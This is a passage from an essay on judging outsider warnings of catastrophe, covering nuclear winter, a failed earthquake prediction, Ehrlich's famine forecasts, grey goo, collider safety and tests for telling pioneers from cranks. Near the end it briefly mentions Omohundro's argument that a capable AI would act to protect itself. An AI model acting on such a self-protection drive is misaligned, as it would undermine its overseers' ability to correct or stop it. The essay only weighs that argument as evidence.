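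Only part of this story involves outsiders. Luis Alvarez was an outsider to paleontology, but he worked with his son, a geologist, much as Ballantyne would advise. The people who warned about future impacts were planetary scientists talking about the objects they studied. Specialists already owned the question of what caused the extinction and defended their answers with some passion. The question of danger to living people came much closer to having no owner, since astronomers tracked asteroids out of interest in the solar system and no one had the job of checking whether one was heading for Earth. NASA now has that job, which makes this the clearest of the three cases of a question acquiring an owner.

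### Smoke from burning cities

The asteroid work led almost directly to the idea of nuclear winter, because a war might darken the sky in much the same way. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had helped show in the early 1970s that aircraft emissions could damage the ozone layer. He had later collected smoke in Brazil to check how much carbon dioxide came from burning forests. When he read an official American assessment of nuclear war, he noticed that it dealt with dust but hardly with smoke. In 1982, he and the chemist John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war set fire to a million square kilometers of forest, and added that burning cities might be worse.

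In 1975, the National Academy of Sciences compared the dust from a nuclear war with that from a large volcanic eruption, which might cool the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two. It concluded that the effects would probably stay "within normal global climatic variability", though it couldn't rule out something more dramatic. Some critics objected that firestorms might pollute the air badly enough to drive humanity extinct, but they hadn't calculated how much smoke there would be. Experts had answered the question reasonably for dust, but no one had worked out the effects of smoke, which mattered most.

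Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did the calculation that made nuclear winter famous. Sagan's magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1983) explains that their method came from calculating how much a dust storm should cool the surface of Mars. He and his colleagues then applied it to volcanoes on Earth, and the results, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years.

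*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, *Science*, 1983) reported that a war using several thousand megatons of explosives could reduce light to a few percent of normal and cool the land to between −15°C and −25°C. It also reported that 100 megatons exploded over cities might be enough to keep the land below freezing for months.

To see how fragile such numbers were, consider how the group estimated the smoke. Levi and Rothman (1985), in a review also called *Nuclear winter*, set it out as a product:

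smoke = area burned × fuel burned per square meter × share of fuel that turns into smoke × share not immediately rained out

For the outer parts of cities, which produced more than half of the smoke, this gives

228,000 km² × 15 kg/m² × 0.045 × 0.75 ≈ 115 million tonnes

If each of the four factors were half as large, the answer would be about 7 million tonnes. Nobody knew any of the factors well. When Levi and Rothman combined their own ranges for them, across cities and forests, the total ranged from 4 to 318 million tonnes.

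Levi and Rothman were particularly doubtful about the 100-megaton war. The group had gotten so much smoke from so few bombs by changing its assumptions about fuel and smoke, which raised the total nearly tenfold. Levi and Rothman estimated that the bombs would also have to burn the centers of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people, which makes it strange to call this a low threshold.

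Another weakness was that the model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air over a planet without oceans. The group acknowledged that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts. Three-dimensional models soon gave generally smaller temperature drops. By 1986 Schneider and a colleague were arguing that a war would more likely bring a dangerous "nuclear fall" than an apocalyptic winter.

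Politics made the evidence harder to judge. Weart says that Sagan's group announced its results explicitly to promote arms control, and that most of the critics who pointed out the flaws opposed disarmament. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a propagandizer, but claimed only that there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would be fine. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists still divide by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross plainly sympathizes with the civilians, but his account is a good reason not to count agreement within either group as many independent opinions.

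### Forty years of nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter largely stopped after the Cold War and picked up again in 2007, when several of the original scientists modeled a war between India and Pakistan. The models have improved greatly since then. Eos described one simulation in which a full war between the United States and Russia put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. After two or three years, temperatures were nearly 10°C below normal, and rainfall dropped by about 58%.

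*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulates smaller amounts of soot, between 12 and 24 million tonnes, in a Canadian climate model. In years 6 to 15, the world was about 0.6°C cooler than normal with 24 million tonnes and about 0.2°C cooler with 12 million. Doubling the soot more than tripled the lasting effect because sunlight heats a thicker cloud of soot and lifts more of it to heights where it stays for years. With the smallest amount, the world warmed slightly in the first summer. This is one model with a fairly crude upper atmosphere, and other groups will need to check the warming.

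A regional nuclear war could still do a lot of damage. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by an average of about 1°C in the first year, but Russia cooled by about 5°C and the United States by about 4°C. The effects lasted roughly six years.

Congress asked for a new official assessment, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report sets out four scenarios, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, and notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. The committee did no modeling and didn't estimate how cold it would get in any scenario. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about what would burn, how much soot the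 fires would make, and how high the soot would rise. According to Ross's summary of the research the committee reviewed, most studies agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about whether that much would get there.

These are largely the uncertainties that Levi and Rothman listed in 1985. Climate scientists improved the part of the problem within their field, but there was little progress on the part that depended on burning cities. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

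The scientists who warned of nuclear winter were outsiders only to military planning. Crutzen was an atmospheric chemist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, and the others had spent years calculating how dust affects sunlight. But no field owned the question of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Weapons experts studied blast and local fallout because commanders needed to know about those, and climate scientists had no particular reason to think about targets. The question is still little studied. In CISAC's notice for his October 2026 lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon counts thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs and tens on the effects of a nuclear war. He also says that no federal agency has set up a research program on the subject in forty years. Toon has an obvious interest in such a program, but the National Academies also found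 too little modeling and called for a coordinated effort.

Crutzen and Sagan's group were right that smoke deserved study and that the 1975 assessment had missed something large. Their claim that a major war could cause severe cooling remains plausible, but it depends on the soot. The claim about 100 megatons was much weaker, and it had the most dramatic implications for policy.

### Credit for the question and credit for the answer

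The outsiders in these three cases all brought a tested skill from another field. Callendar understood heat and gases, Luis Alvarez knew how physicists detect tiny traces of an element, and Sagan's colleagues had checked their method on Mars and on volcanoes. The cases give a trained scientist good reason to apply a working method to a question that falls between fields, but they give much less support to someone who finds the arguments convincing without having a method that has worked elsewhere. The cases are also famous partly because they turned out well, so a fair estimate of how often outsiders are right has to include the warnings that were wrong.

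Even with those advantages, all three groups were better at identifying the question than at getting the details of the answer right. For a question to deserve study, the danger only has to be plausible, serious, and not yet ruled out. Crutzen could show that much by noticing that a report had left out smoke, but he would have needed to know how cities burn to get the answer right.

How quickly these questions were settled depended mostly on whether anyone could check the answers. Geologists could look for iridium in other countries, and astronomers could count asteroids, so those disputes moved quickly. Nobody can run an experiment to measure the soot from a nuclear war. Nobody can safely test an AI catastrophe either, although researchers can now test real AI systems for some of the behavior that would lead up to one, which was impossible in 2012.

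These cases give our reader in 2012 a good reason not to be put off by the indifference of established fields. They also suggest looking for the specific thing that the experts left out, as Crutzen did, and trying to get somebody to measure it. Getting it measured can take a long time. According to Toon's lecture notice, nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

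## Outsider alarms that proved unfounded or exaggerated

Some scientists were right about asteroids and smoke, but other clever people have applied an idea from one field to another, announced a catastrophe, and been wrong. In several of these cases a competent field already existed, so anyone who thought there were no experts to ask was mistaken before looking at the argument.

### The earthquake of December 3, 1990

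Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology and no training in seismology, predicted a 50% chance of a major earthquake on about December 3, 1990, in the New Madrid seismic zone, which runs through Missouri and several neighboring states. He had taught himself climatology, held dozens of patents, and sold a newsletter for $225 a year. The date he gave was implausible, but the location was plausible because huge earthquakes had struck there in the winter of 1811–12.

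The moon and sun raise tides in rock as well as in the sea, and Browning thought an unusually strong tide could set off an earthquake on a fault already close to slipping. Eleven specialists reviewed his prediction in October 1990, and *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) reprinted their report. The tide due on December 3 was less than 1% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and no significant earthquake had happened on either date. Seismologists at Memphis State University added that two of the three great earthquakes of 1811–12 had come near low points in the tidal cycle. They put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. Browning's figure was 30,000 times higher, and he based it on a change in pressure no bigger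 than a weather front can cause.

Many people believed him because of his record. Indiana University's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* recalls that a Memphis newspaper introduced him as a scientist who had correctly predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. A tape of his talk showed that he had predicted several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more "around the world" at about that time, and perhaps a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes that large occur each year. If they strike at random, any five-day period has a 78% chance of at least one.

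Browning also had the support of a geophysicist, David Stewart, who directed a university earthquake center in Missouri. Stewart told reporters that Browning had made several very successful predictions and that his record couldn't be ignored. This support let newspapers present the matter as a dispute between scientists. It was late October before two newspapers revealed that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake predictions in the 1970s.

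No earthquake occurred, but in Missouri alone, homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance, and school closures kept up to 40,000 students at home on December 3. More than 30 satellite trucks parked in New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

One quiet day is weak evidence against a 50% forecast, since it was only twice as likely if the seismologists were right as if Browning was. But he had also given roughly even odds of an earthquake in Tokyo and of one in California, and Stewart calculated an 87% chance of at least one of the three. A quiet day in all three places was therefore nearly eight times as likely if the seismologists were right. Five days before the date, Browning's daughter told a reporter that they hadn't changed their projection.

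Seismologists couldn't say when the next big New Madrid earthquake would come, but they could judge whether tides would predict it, and they were slow to tell the public what they had concluded. Regional seismologists had rejected the tide-based prediction in a memo by July, but the national panel that evaluates earthquake predictions at first declined to review it because it seemed scientifically insignificant. Emergency planners had asked for a review in May and got one five months later. Spence and colleagues had the impression that people stayed calmer around Memphis, where the university mailed out a rebuttal with its safety leaflets. Elsewhere, some people seem to have taken the experts' reticence as a sign that the question was open.

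### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known to his peers for research on how butterflies and flowering plants evolved together, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. In the late 1960s he turned to human population. Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes a 1967 article in which he predicted famines and gave dates for them. He repeated the forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne.

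| Ehrlich's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Vast famines between 1970 and 1985 (1967) | Terrible famines in a few countries, including Cambodia and Ethiopia |
| Hundreds of millions of people starve in the 1970s (1968) | Several million famine deaths in all the years since the late 1960s |
| A substantial increase in the world death rate (1968) | The death rate fell |

The estimate of several million comes from Population Connection's *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, which is sympathetic to him. It says he couldn't foresee the success of the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops and better farming methods. But plant breeders already had some of these crops, and farmers in India and Pakistan were planting the new wheat before his book came out.

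The forecast can't be defended by arguing that his warning helped prevent the disaster, because he predicted that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity*, a hostile article, quotes this from the book's opening lines.

Experts did study the question, but in two separate fields: demographers studied population growth and agricultural scientists studied food. Some agricultural experts also feared famine. An outsider who consulted both groups in 1968 might well have been worried, but would have had little reason to be certain that famine was coming. Within about ten years, harvests had shown that the fear was exaggerated.

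Ehrlich never conceded. According to Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026), in 2008 he was still predicting a rise in the death rate, and in 2023 he tweeted that if he was always wrong then so was science, because his work was always peer-reviewed. Peer review is a poor defense of a failed prediction, because even careful reviewers can't check a forecast against future harvests.

Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth also influenced oppressive policies, Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*. Governments that acted on the most frightening forecast could hurt people who would not have starved.

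### Grey goo

Eric Drexler's warning came much closer to addressing a question that nobody owned, because the technology didn't exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he introduced the term "nanotechnology" for tiny machines that would build products with atomic precision. Some might also copy themselves. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen, outcompeted real ones and reduced all life on Earth to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

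In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper that played down the grey goo scenario. Drexler explained their reasoning in a short article, *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004). Machines that can't copy themselves turned out to be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing. A desktop factory about as mobile as a printer could replace the swarm of tiny self-copying machines. Nobody would then have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires, so he called grey goo an "obsolete distraction".

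Drexler acknowledged that no physical law forbids grey goo. His argument about incentives also applies better to companies than to someone who wants to do harm. He had reasons to calm people down, since he had spent eighteen years promoting nanotechnology and thought the fear of grey goo was hindering research. Still, he was open about having changed his emphasis, and he gave a technical reason that others could check.

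Chemists, physicists and biologists all knew something relevant, but no field was responsible for assessing the dangers of hypothetical machines, so much of the response to Drexler came from his own small circle. He wrote that researchers had begun to drop small self-replicating designs more than ten years earlier, which means the public kept fearing a design that specialists had largely abandoned.

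Drexler said he would still have described the worst case in 1986, though under a duller name. That seems reasonable, because he presented it as a possibility to guard against, without giving a date or claiming it was likely. Nothing has refuted it the way harvests refuted Ehrlich. People worried about AI in 2012 were also reasoning about machines nobody knew how to build, and they too had to allow that engineers might build something quite different.

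### Black holes and strange matter

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or change empty space into a different state that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. They also feared it might create a *strangelet*, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

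Four physicists, two of them from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed these fears for the laboratory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, called all three "firmly excluded". A dangerous strangelet would need to meet four conditions, including a negative electric charge, and they thought each condition unlikely. They also appealed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had happened in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. If none of the natural ones had destroyed space as we know it, the chance that RHIC would do so was at most about

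(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The question fell within the physicists' field, and they answered it within months. But the critics had found a real gap. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously studied in detail what a strangelet might do.

For strangelets, the cosmic-ray argument needs more assumptions, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray might be moving too fast to do any damage where it landed. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered collisions in open space. Any dangerous strangelets made there would eventually end up inside stars and make them explode, and stars explode too rarely for this to be common. They concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to escape the argument.

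Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a weakness in some of this reasoning in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on lucky planets would be around to notice that theirs had survived.

Most of the fear then shifted to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), new work in string theory had undermined an early assurance that colliders couldn't make black holes. Physicists still expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had ever seen one do so. A 2008 analysis therefore added the backup argument that if colliders could make black holes that lasted and grew quickly, cosmic rays would also have made them inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, and those stars wouldn't have survived as long as they have. The LHC's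 official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns".

Opponents who feared that the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole asked a court in Hawaii to stop it, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, points out that a neutral expert witness would have been hard to find, since every expert had a personal stake in either a physics career or their own survival.

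### When the safety argument might be wrong

The best criticism of the safety reviews didn't depend on black holes at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a calculation tells you the chance of disaster only if its reasoning is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

A safety report might calculate a risk of 10⁻⁹. But if you think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possible flaw adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk, a thousand times the reported figure. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support an estimate below 10⁻⁴⁰, which *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says a physicist once gave for the danger from black holes at the LHC.

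Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate that at least 1 in 1,000 scientific arguments may be seriously flawed. They counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of containing one. They concluded that the LHC safety report shouldn't be treated as the final assessment of the collider's safety.

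Their point about small probabilities is right, but the estimated risk depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the objections to the cosmic-ray evidence, even if correct, wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw they had found, they still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. RHIC and the LHC have since run for years, and RHIC data strengthened the physicists' case that the LHC wouldn't produce strangelets.

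The same reasoning applies to arguments that disaster is nearly certain. Someone whose argument gives a 99% chance of AI catastrophe should also allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed, which will usually lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a risk estimate with several independent arguments, as the physicists did for black holes, so that a mistake in one does not invalidate the others.

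### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed with only minor problems.

The Y2K bug caused little trouble, probably partly because the repairs worked and partly because the danger was exaggerated. Some countries that had done much less to prepare also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had made elsewhere. Programmers clearly owned the question, and many of them found and fixed real faults. The gloomier forecasts of social collapse went well beyond what programmers knew.

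### How often are outsiders right?

These cases can't be used to estimate how often outsiders are right, because all seven are famous. If climate change, asteroids and nuclear winter count as successes, and Browning, Ehrlich, Drexler and the colliders as failures, the success rate is almost half, but that leaves out the predictions that were forgotten. Between 1977 and 1990, the panel that eventually reviewed Browning's prediction received about 300 earthquake predictions, and hardly anyone remembers the others.

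Suppose that outsiders raise 1,000 alarms, 20 of them are right, and people later remember 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. They would remember 18 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms they remember would be right, compared with 2% of all alarms. If outsiders had raised only 200 alarms, again with 20 right, and people had remembered 11% of the false ones, the remembered record would be the same, but 10% of all alarms would have been right. So we can't infer how often outsiders' alarms are right from a list of well-known cases, however long it is.

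Outsiders can also look worse than they are. If people act on a correct warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may look foolish afterwards, as warnings about the year-2000 bug now do to some people. Other alarms haven't had time to come true. Anyone listing failed alarms in 1950 would probably have included Callendar's.

Gregory Lewis argues that mavericks who turn out to be wrong outnumber those who turn out to be right. He's almost certainly correct, because it is easy to predict an earthquake and most people who do are never heard about again. So when our reader in 2012 knew only that an intelligent outsider was predicting a catastrophe, they should have assumed the outsider was probably wrong.

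But an alarm can be worth investigating even if most alarms like it are wrong. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. If a proper review costs $1 million and a true warning would let people avoid $10 billion of damage, the review is worth its cost when the alarm has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. In this example, even alarms that are wrong 98% of the time would be well worth reviewing.

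Price used this principle against the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks dismissing the danger requires a much stronger case than taking it seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, roughly one in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If Ord and colleagues are right about how often arguments fail, hardly any single argument could show that a risk was that low, so we could almost never dismiss an alarm under this standard.

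A well-known objection is that anyone could demand attention for any claim by making the predicted disaster big enough. Price replies that this isn't a problem for AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny and leading AI scientists are among those raising the concern. A high claimed probability doesn't help much by itself, since Browning claimed 50%. The scientists' involvement is a better reason, but it was available in 2023 and mostly not in 2012.

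The low bar also works much better for investigating than for acting. Ehrlich's forecast deserved a careful look, but it didn't justify coercing anyone. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning's prediction with making people in the region better prepared for earthquakes, but Spence and colleagues put its economic impact at many tens of millions of dollars. The specialists took less than two weeks to prepare their report, so a review in May would have been well worth the effort even though Browning was wrong. But spending two weeks on each of the 300 predictions the panel had received would have taken more than eleven years, so someone has to decide which alarms to check first.

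## Telling a pioneer from a crank

The panel that reviewed Browning's prediction couldn't have spent two weeks on each of the 300 others it had received. Someone who hears warnings about questions that no expert community owns has a similar problem. They may be able to judge which warnings to examine first, even though they can't yet tell which are true.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered an easier problem: how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, as a juror must when each side brings its own witness. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five become less useful when no field covers the question, but some lose much more than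 others.

### Goldman's evidence without a field

A layperson usually can't check the premises of a technical argument. Goldman thinks they can still notice when one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never replies. He warns against relying on how smoothly people answer, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are. On a question that no expert community owns, there may be no opposing expert, so an author may never have lost a debate simply because nobody has debated them.

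But assessing the argument yourself has a better chance of working here than on questions that have experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's approach, but agrees that laypeople shouldn't try to settle experts' disputes by judging the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them a significant edge. When a question has no experts, nobody has that edge, at least on the parts that no nearby field covers.

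Agreement helps only if the people who agree are somewhat independent. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. Suppose Xavier and Yvonne both believe a claim. Their combined evidence is

(how much likelier Xavier is to believe it if it is true than if it is false) × (how much likelier Yvonne is to agree with Xavier if it is true than if it is false)

If Yvonne believes whatever Xavier believes, the second factor is 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if she follows him only 40% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to follow him whether he's right or wrong. Her agreement adds evidence only if she reached the claim by a separate route or examined Xavier's reasons in a way that might have exposed a mistake. A large online community that learned its arguments from one writer's essays may therefore provide very little evidence beyond that writer's opinion.

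Credentials are less useful for judging someone's work on a question that no field has studied. A degree shows that people in a field were satisfied with someone's grasp of its facts and methods, but nobody can certify a grasp of such a question. Specialists can still assess the steps of an argument that fall within their own fields.

Conflicts of interest are still fairly easy to check for. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests helps most when only one side has something to gain, and in the dispute about AI both sides did.

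Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone can calculate whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore recognize an expert who keeps getting such questions right without understanding how the expert does it. Nobody can have a track record on human extinction, so we have to use people's records on other questions and any smaller predictions they made along the way.

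### Six tests

What is left of Goldman's list, together with the cases of outsiders who were right and wrong, suggests six tests:

- *The claim builds on what nearby fields have found.* If a claim requires most of geology to be wrong, all the evidence for geology is evidence against it.
- *It is specific enough to fail.* Otherwise nobody can find out that the author is wrong, including the author.
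- *The author states the best objections and answers them.* Without a field there may be no opponents to raise them.
- *Specialists who study the claim take it more seriously than they did before.* A good argument should look better to people who know more.
- *The author corrects errors.* Anyone working on a new subject will make mistakes, and here there may be nobody else to fix them.
- *The author claims few revolutions.* Major discoveries are rare, so a person who announces ten of them probably has low standards.

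The test with specialists is the hardest to fake. Lewis (2017) advises in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people who think they have powerful new evidence publish it and see how experts respond. If it persuades the experts, the evidence was as strong as it seemed. If they hardly change their minds, it was probably weaker, and concluding that they are biased against outsiders is suspiciously convenient. He also describes a bet, credited to Pablo Stafforini, in which a contrarian and a skeptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. The skeptic pays the fee if the expert's view changes significantly, and otherwise the contrarian does. On a question that no expert community owns, they could hire a specialist from a nearby field to judge one step of the argument.

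Explaining why experts have ignored an idea doesn't count toward any of the six tests. Lewis points out that most crackpots have such an explanation, in the form of a persecution story. These explanations can at least be checked. Yudkowsky imagines a cynic who says American hospitals let some babies die of liver damage because parents don't really care about newborns. But when Omegaven, a drug that could prevent many of these deaths, was illegal to sell across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it. People who say that AI researchers ignored a danger for the sake of their careers should look for similar evidence, such as whether researchers with secure jobs behaved differently.

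### The crackpot index and the lifetime limit

Gruenberger (1962), in *A Measure for Crackpots*, offered a 13-item checklist for identifying crackpots, with items including public verifiability, humility and paranoia. He applied it to recognized scientists, discredited crackpots and believers in extrasensory perception. One item was the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that people laughed at the steamboat pioneer Robert Fulton and he was right, so someone they laugh at now must be right too. Carl Sagan answered that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown, so being laughed at doesn't show that someone is right.

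The best-known list is *The Crackpot Index* (1998) by John Baez, a mathematical physicist who spent years moderating an online physics discussion group. It starts would-be revolutionaries at −5 points and then adds penalties. A statement widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, or 5 if the author sticks to it despite careful correction. Each word in capital letters adds 5. Comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40, as does alleging a conspiracy by the scientific establishment. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

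The index is partly a joke, but it draws on long experience of people who write to physicists. Much of it depends on physics being a mature field. On an unowned question, there may be few statements that everyone agrees are false, and nobody to offer careful corrections. The penalties for making no testable predictions and for ignoring corrections still make sense without an established field, and they match two of our tests.

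In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky suggests that a person should expect between zero and two chances in their lifetime to substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge by putting in years of work. A few people might count as many as ten, but he says anyone who counts more than that is a crackpot. He compares this to computer security, where an expert may find a flaw somewhere in a large program but wouldn't expect to find one in 20 lines chosen at random.

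Baez's index can identify a crank with only one theory, whom Yudkowsky's limit would miss. The limit is better at identifying a polite, well-read person who is confidently original about everything. But it can also wrongly flag pioneers, since eccentric views seem to be common among geniuses, as Lewis notes.

### Trying the tests on known cases

| Test | Callendar | Alvarez group | Browning | Drexler on grey goo |
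|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on nearby fields | Yes | Mostly, though it upset paleontologists | No | Yes |
| Specific enough to fail | Yes, a warming rate | Yes, a layer to look for worldwide | Yes, a date and a place | No |
| Answers objections | Partly | Partly, with new evidence | No sign of it | Partly, 18 years later |
| Specialists come round | After about 18 years | Within about ten years | No, with one exception | No |
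| Corrects errors | Partly, with better data in 1941 | Little to correct | No | Yes |
| Claims few revolutions | Yes | Yes | No, several disasters | One, but enormous |

The tests separate Browning from Callendar and the Alvarezes. This is encouraging but not surprising, because anyone can choose tests that fit cases whose outcomes they already know. Four cases are also far too few to show that the tests would work on new ones.

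Browning made the most precise prediction of the four. Being specific didn't make him likely to be right, but his prediction had a deadline, so everybody soon knew he was wrong. Drexler's scenario had no deadline.

Callendar's column also shows that the test with specialists can be slow. A reader of the meteorologists' comments in 1938 would have had to mark him down.

### The early writers on AI catastrophe

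A reader in 2012 who applied the tests to the AI writers would have got mixed results. The writers did best on building from nearby fields. Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's argument about self-protection contradict no established result in physics or computer science. AI researchers did expect slower progress, but that was a forecast rather than an established result.

They did worst on being specific, and Baez's scoring would give them 50 points for their lack of testable predictions. They mostly gave no date by which they would admit to being wrong, and no early sign whose absence would count against them. Omohundro did predict how a capable AI would behave, but nobody in 2012 had a machine to test this on.

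These writers deserve partial credit for how they handled objections. Chalmers opened the argument to criticism from other philosophers, but other writers argued mostly with people who already shared their concerns.

Specialists gave no clear answer either. The AAAI panel considered the matter and remained skeptical. Most people who studied it closely were worried, but hardly anyone would have done so without already being worried. Many AI researchers did become more concerned later, but if Selman was right that the main reason was progress in machine perception, their concern came more from new evidence than from the old arguments.

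The tests of character have to be applied to each writer separately. Yudkowsky admitted losing his bet on the Higgs boson and changed his opinion of physicists. But he also believed early on that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Ben Garfinkel raised this in a 2022 review of Yudkowsky's forecasts, whose examples he admitted were cherry-picked. Yudkowsky had also developed his own decision theory, which already takes up half of the limit he suggested. Members of his circle could be bolder still. Lewis quotes a claim that the ancient problem of free will had been "fully and completely dissolved on Less Wrong", the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Good and Omohundro do better on this test, and because the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, a reader put off by Yudkowsky's confidence could have read them instead.

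### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 1 in 200 outsider alarms is sound, meaning that the danger is real, and that 80% of sound alarms pass the tests, compared with 10% of the rest. These numbers are invented. The chance that an alarm is sound, given that it passes, is

(0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.995) ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. It may be easier to picture 2,000 alarms, of which 10 are sound. Eight of the sound ones pass, but so do 199 of the others.

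An alarm that passes is therefore about eight times as likely to be sound as it was before, which is reason enough to investigate it. But someone who believed every alarm that passed would be wrong 96% of the time. For half of the alarms that pass to be sound, the tests would have to let through only about 0.4% of the unsound ones, and no checklist of good habits is likely to be that strict.

The tests still save investigators a lot of work. They'd examine about 26 alarms for each sound one they found, instead of 200, though they'd miss one sound alarm in five. An alarm that fails the tests has about a 0.1% chance of being sound, which may still be too high to ignore if the possible disaster is bad enough. So the tests are better for deciding which alarms to examine first than for deciding which to dismiss.

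The starting figure matters as much as the tests. A reader who thinks an alarm once raised by Turing and Wiener belongs in a better class might start at 1 in 20, and passing the tests would then raise that to about 30%. Nobody has good data for choosing between these starting points. It's also hard to say whether the AI writers passed, since a strict reader would have failed them for being too vague.

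### Betting like a venture capitalist

Lewis looked at people known for being "correct contrarians" and thought even the best of them resembled venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses came true more often than chance would predict but still mostly failed.

A venture capitalist can get rich if one investment in ten returns thirty times the money, even if the other nine go to zero. Investigating ideas has a similar payoff, since a dead end wastes some months and a success may be very valuable. Believing them doesn't, because someone who believes ten ideas, only one of them true, has nine false beliefs. Lewis advises a successful contrarian to keep investigating, but to rely on the consensus until they find something. When no expert community owns the question, there is no consensus, so the contrarian has to use a rough base rate, such as the 1 in 200.

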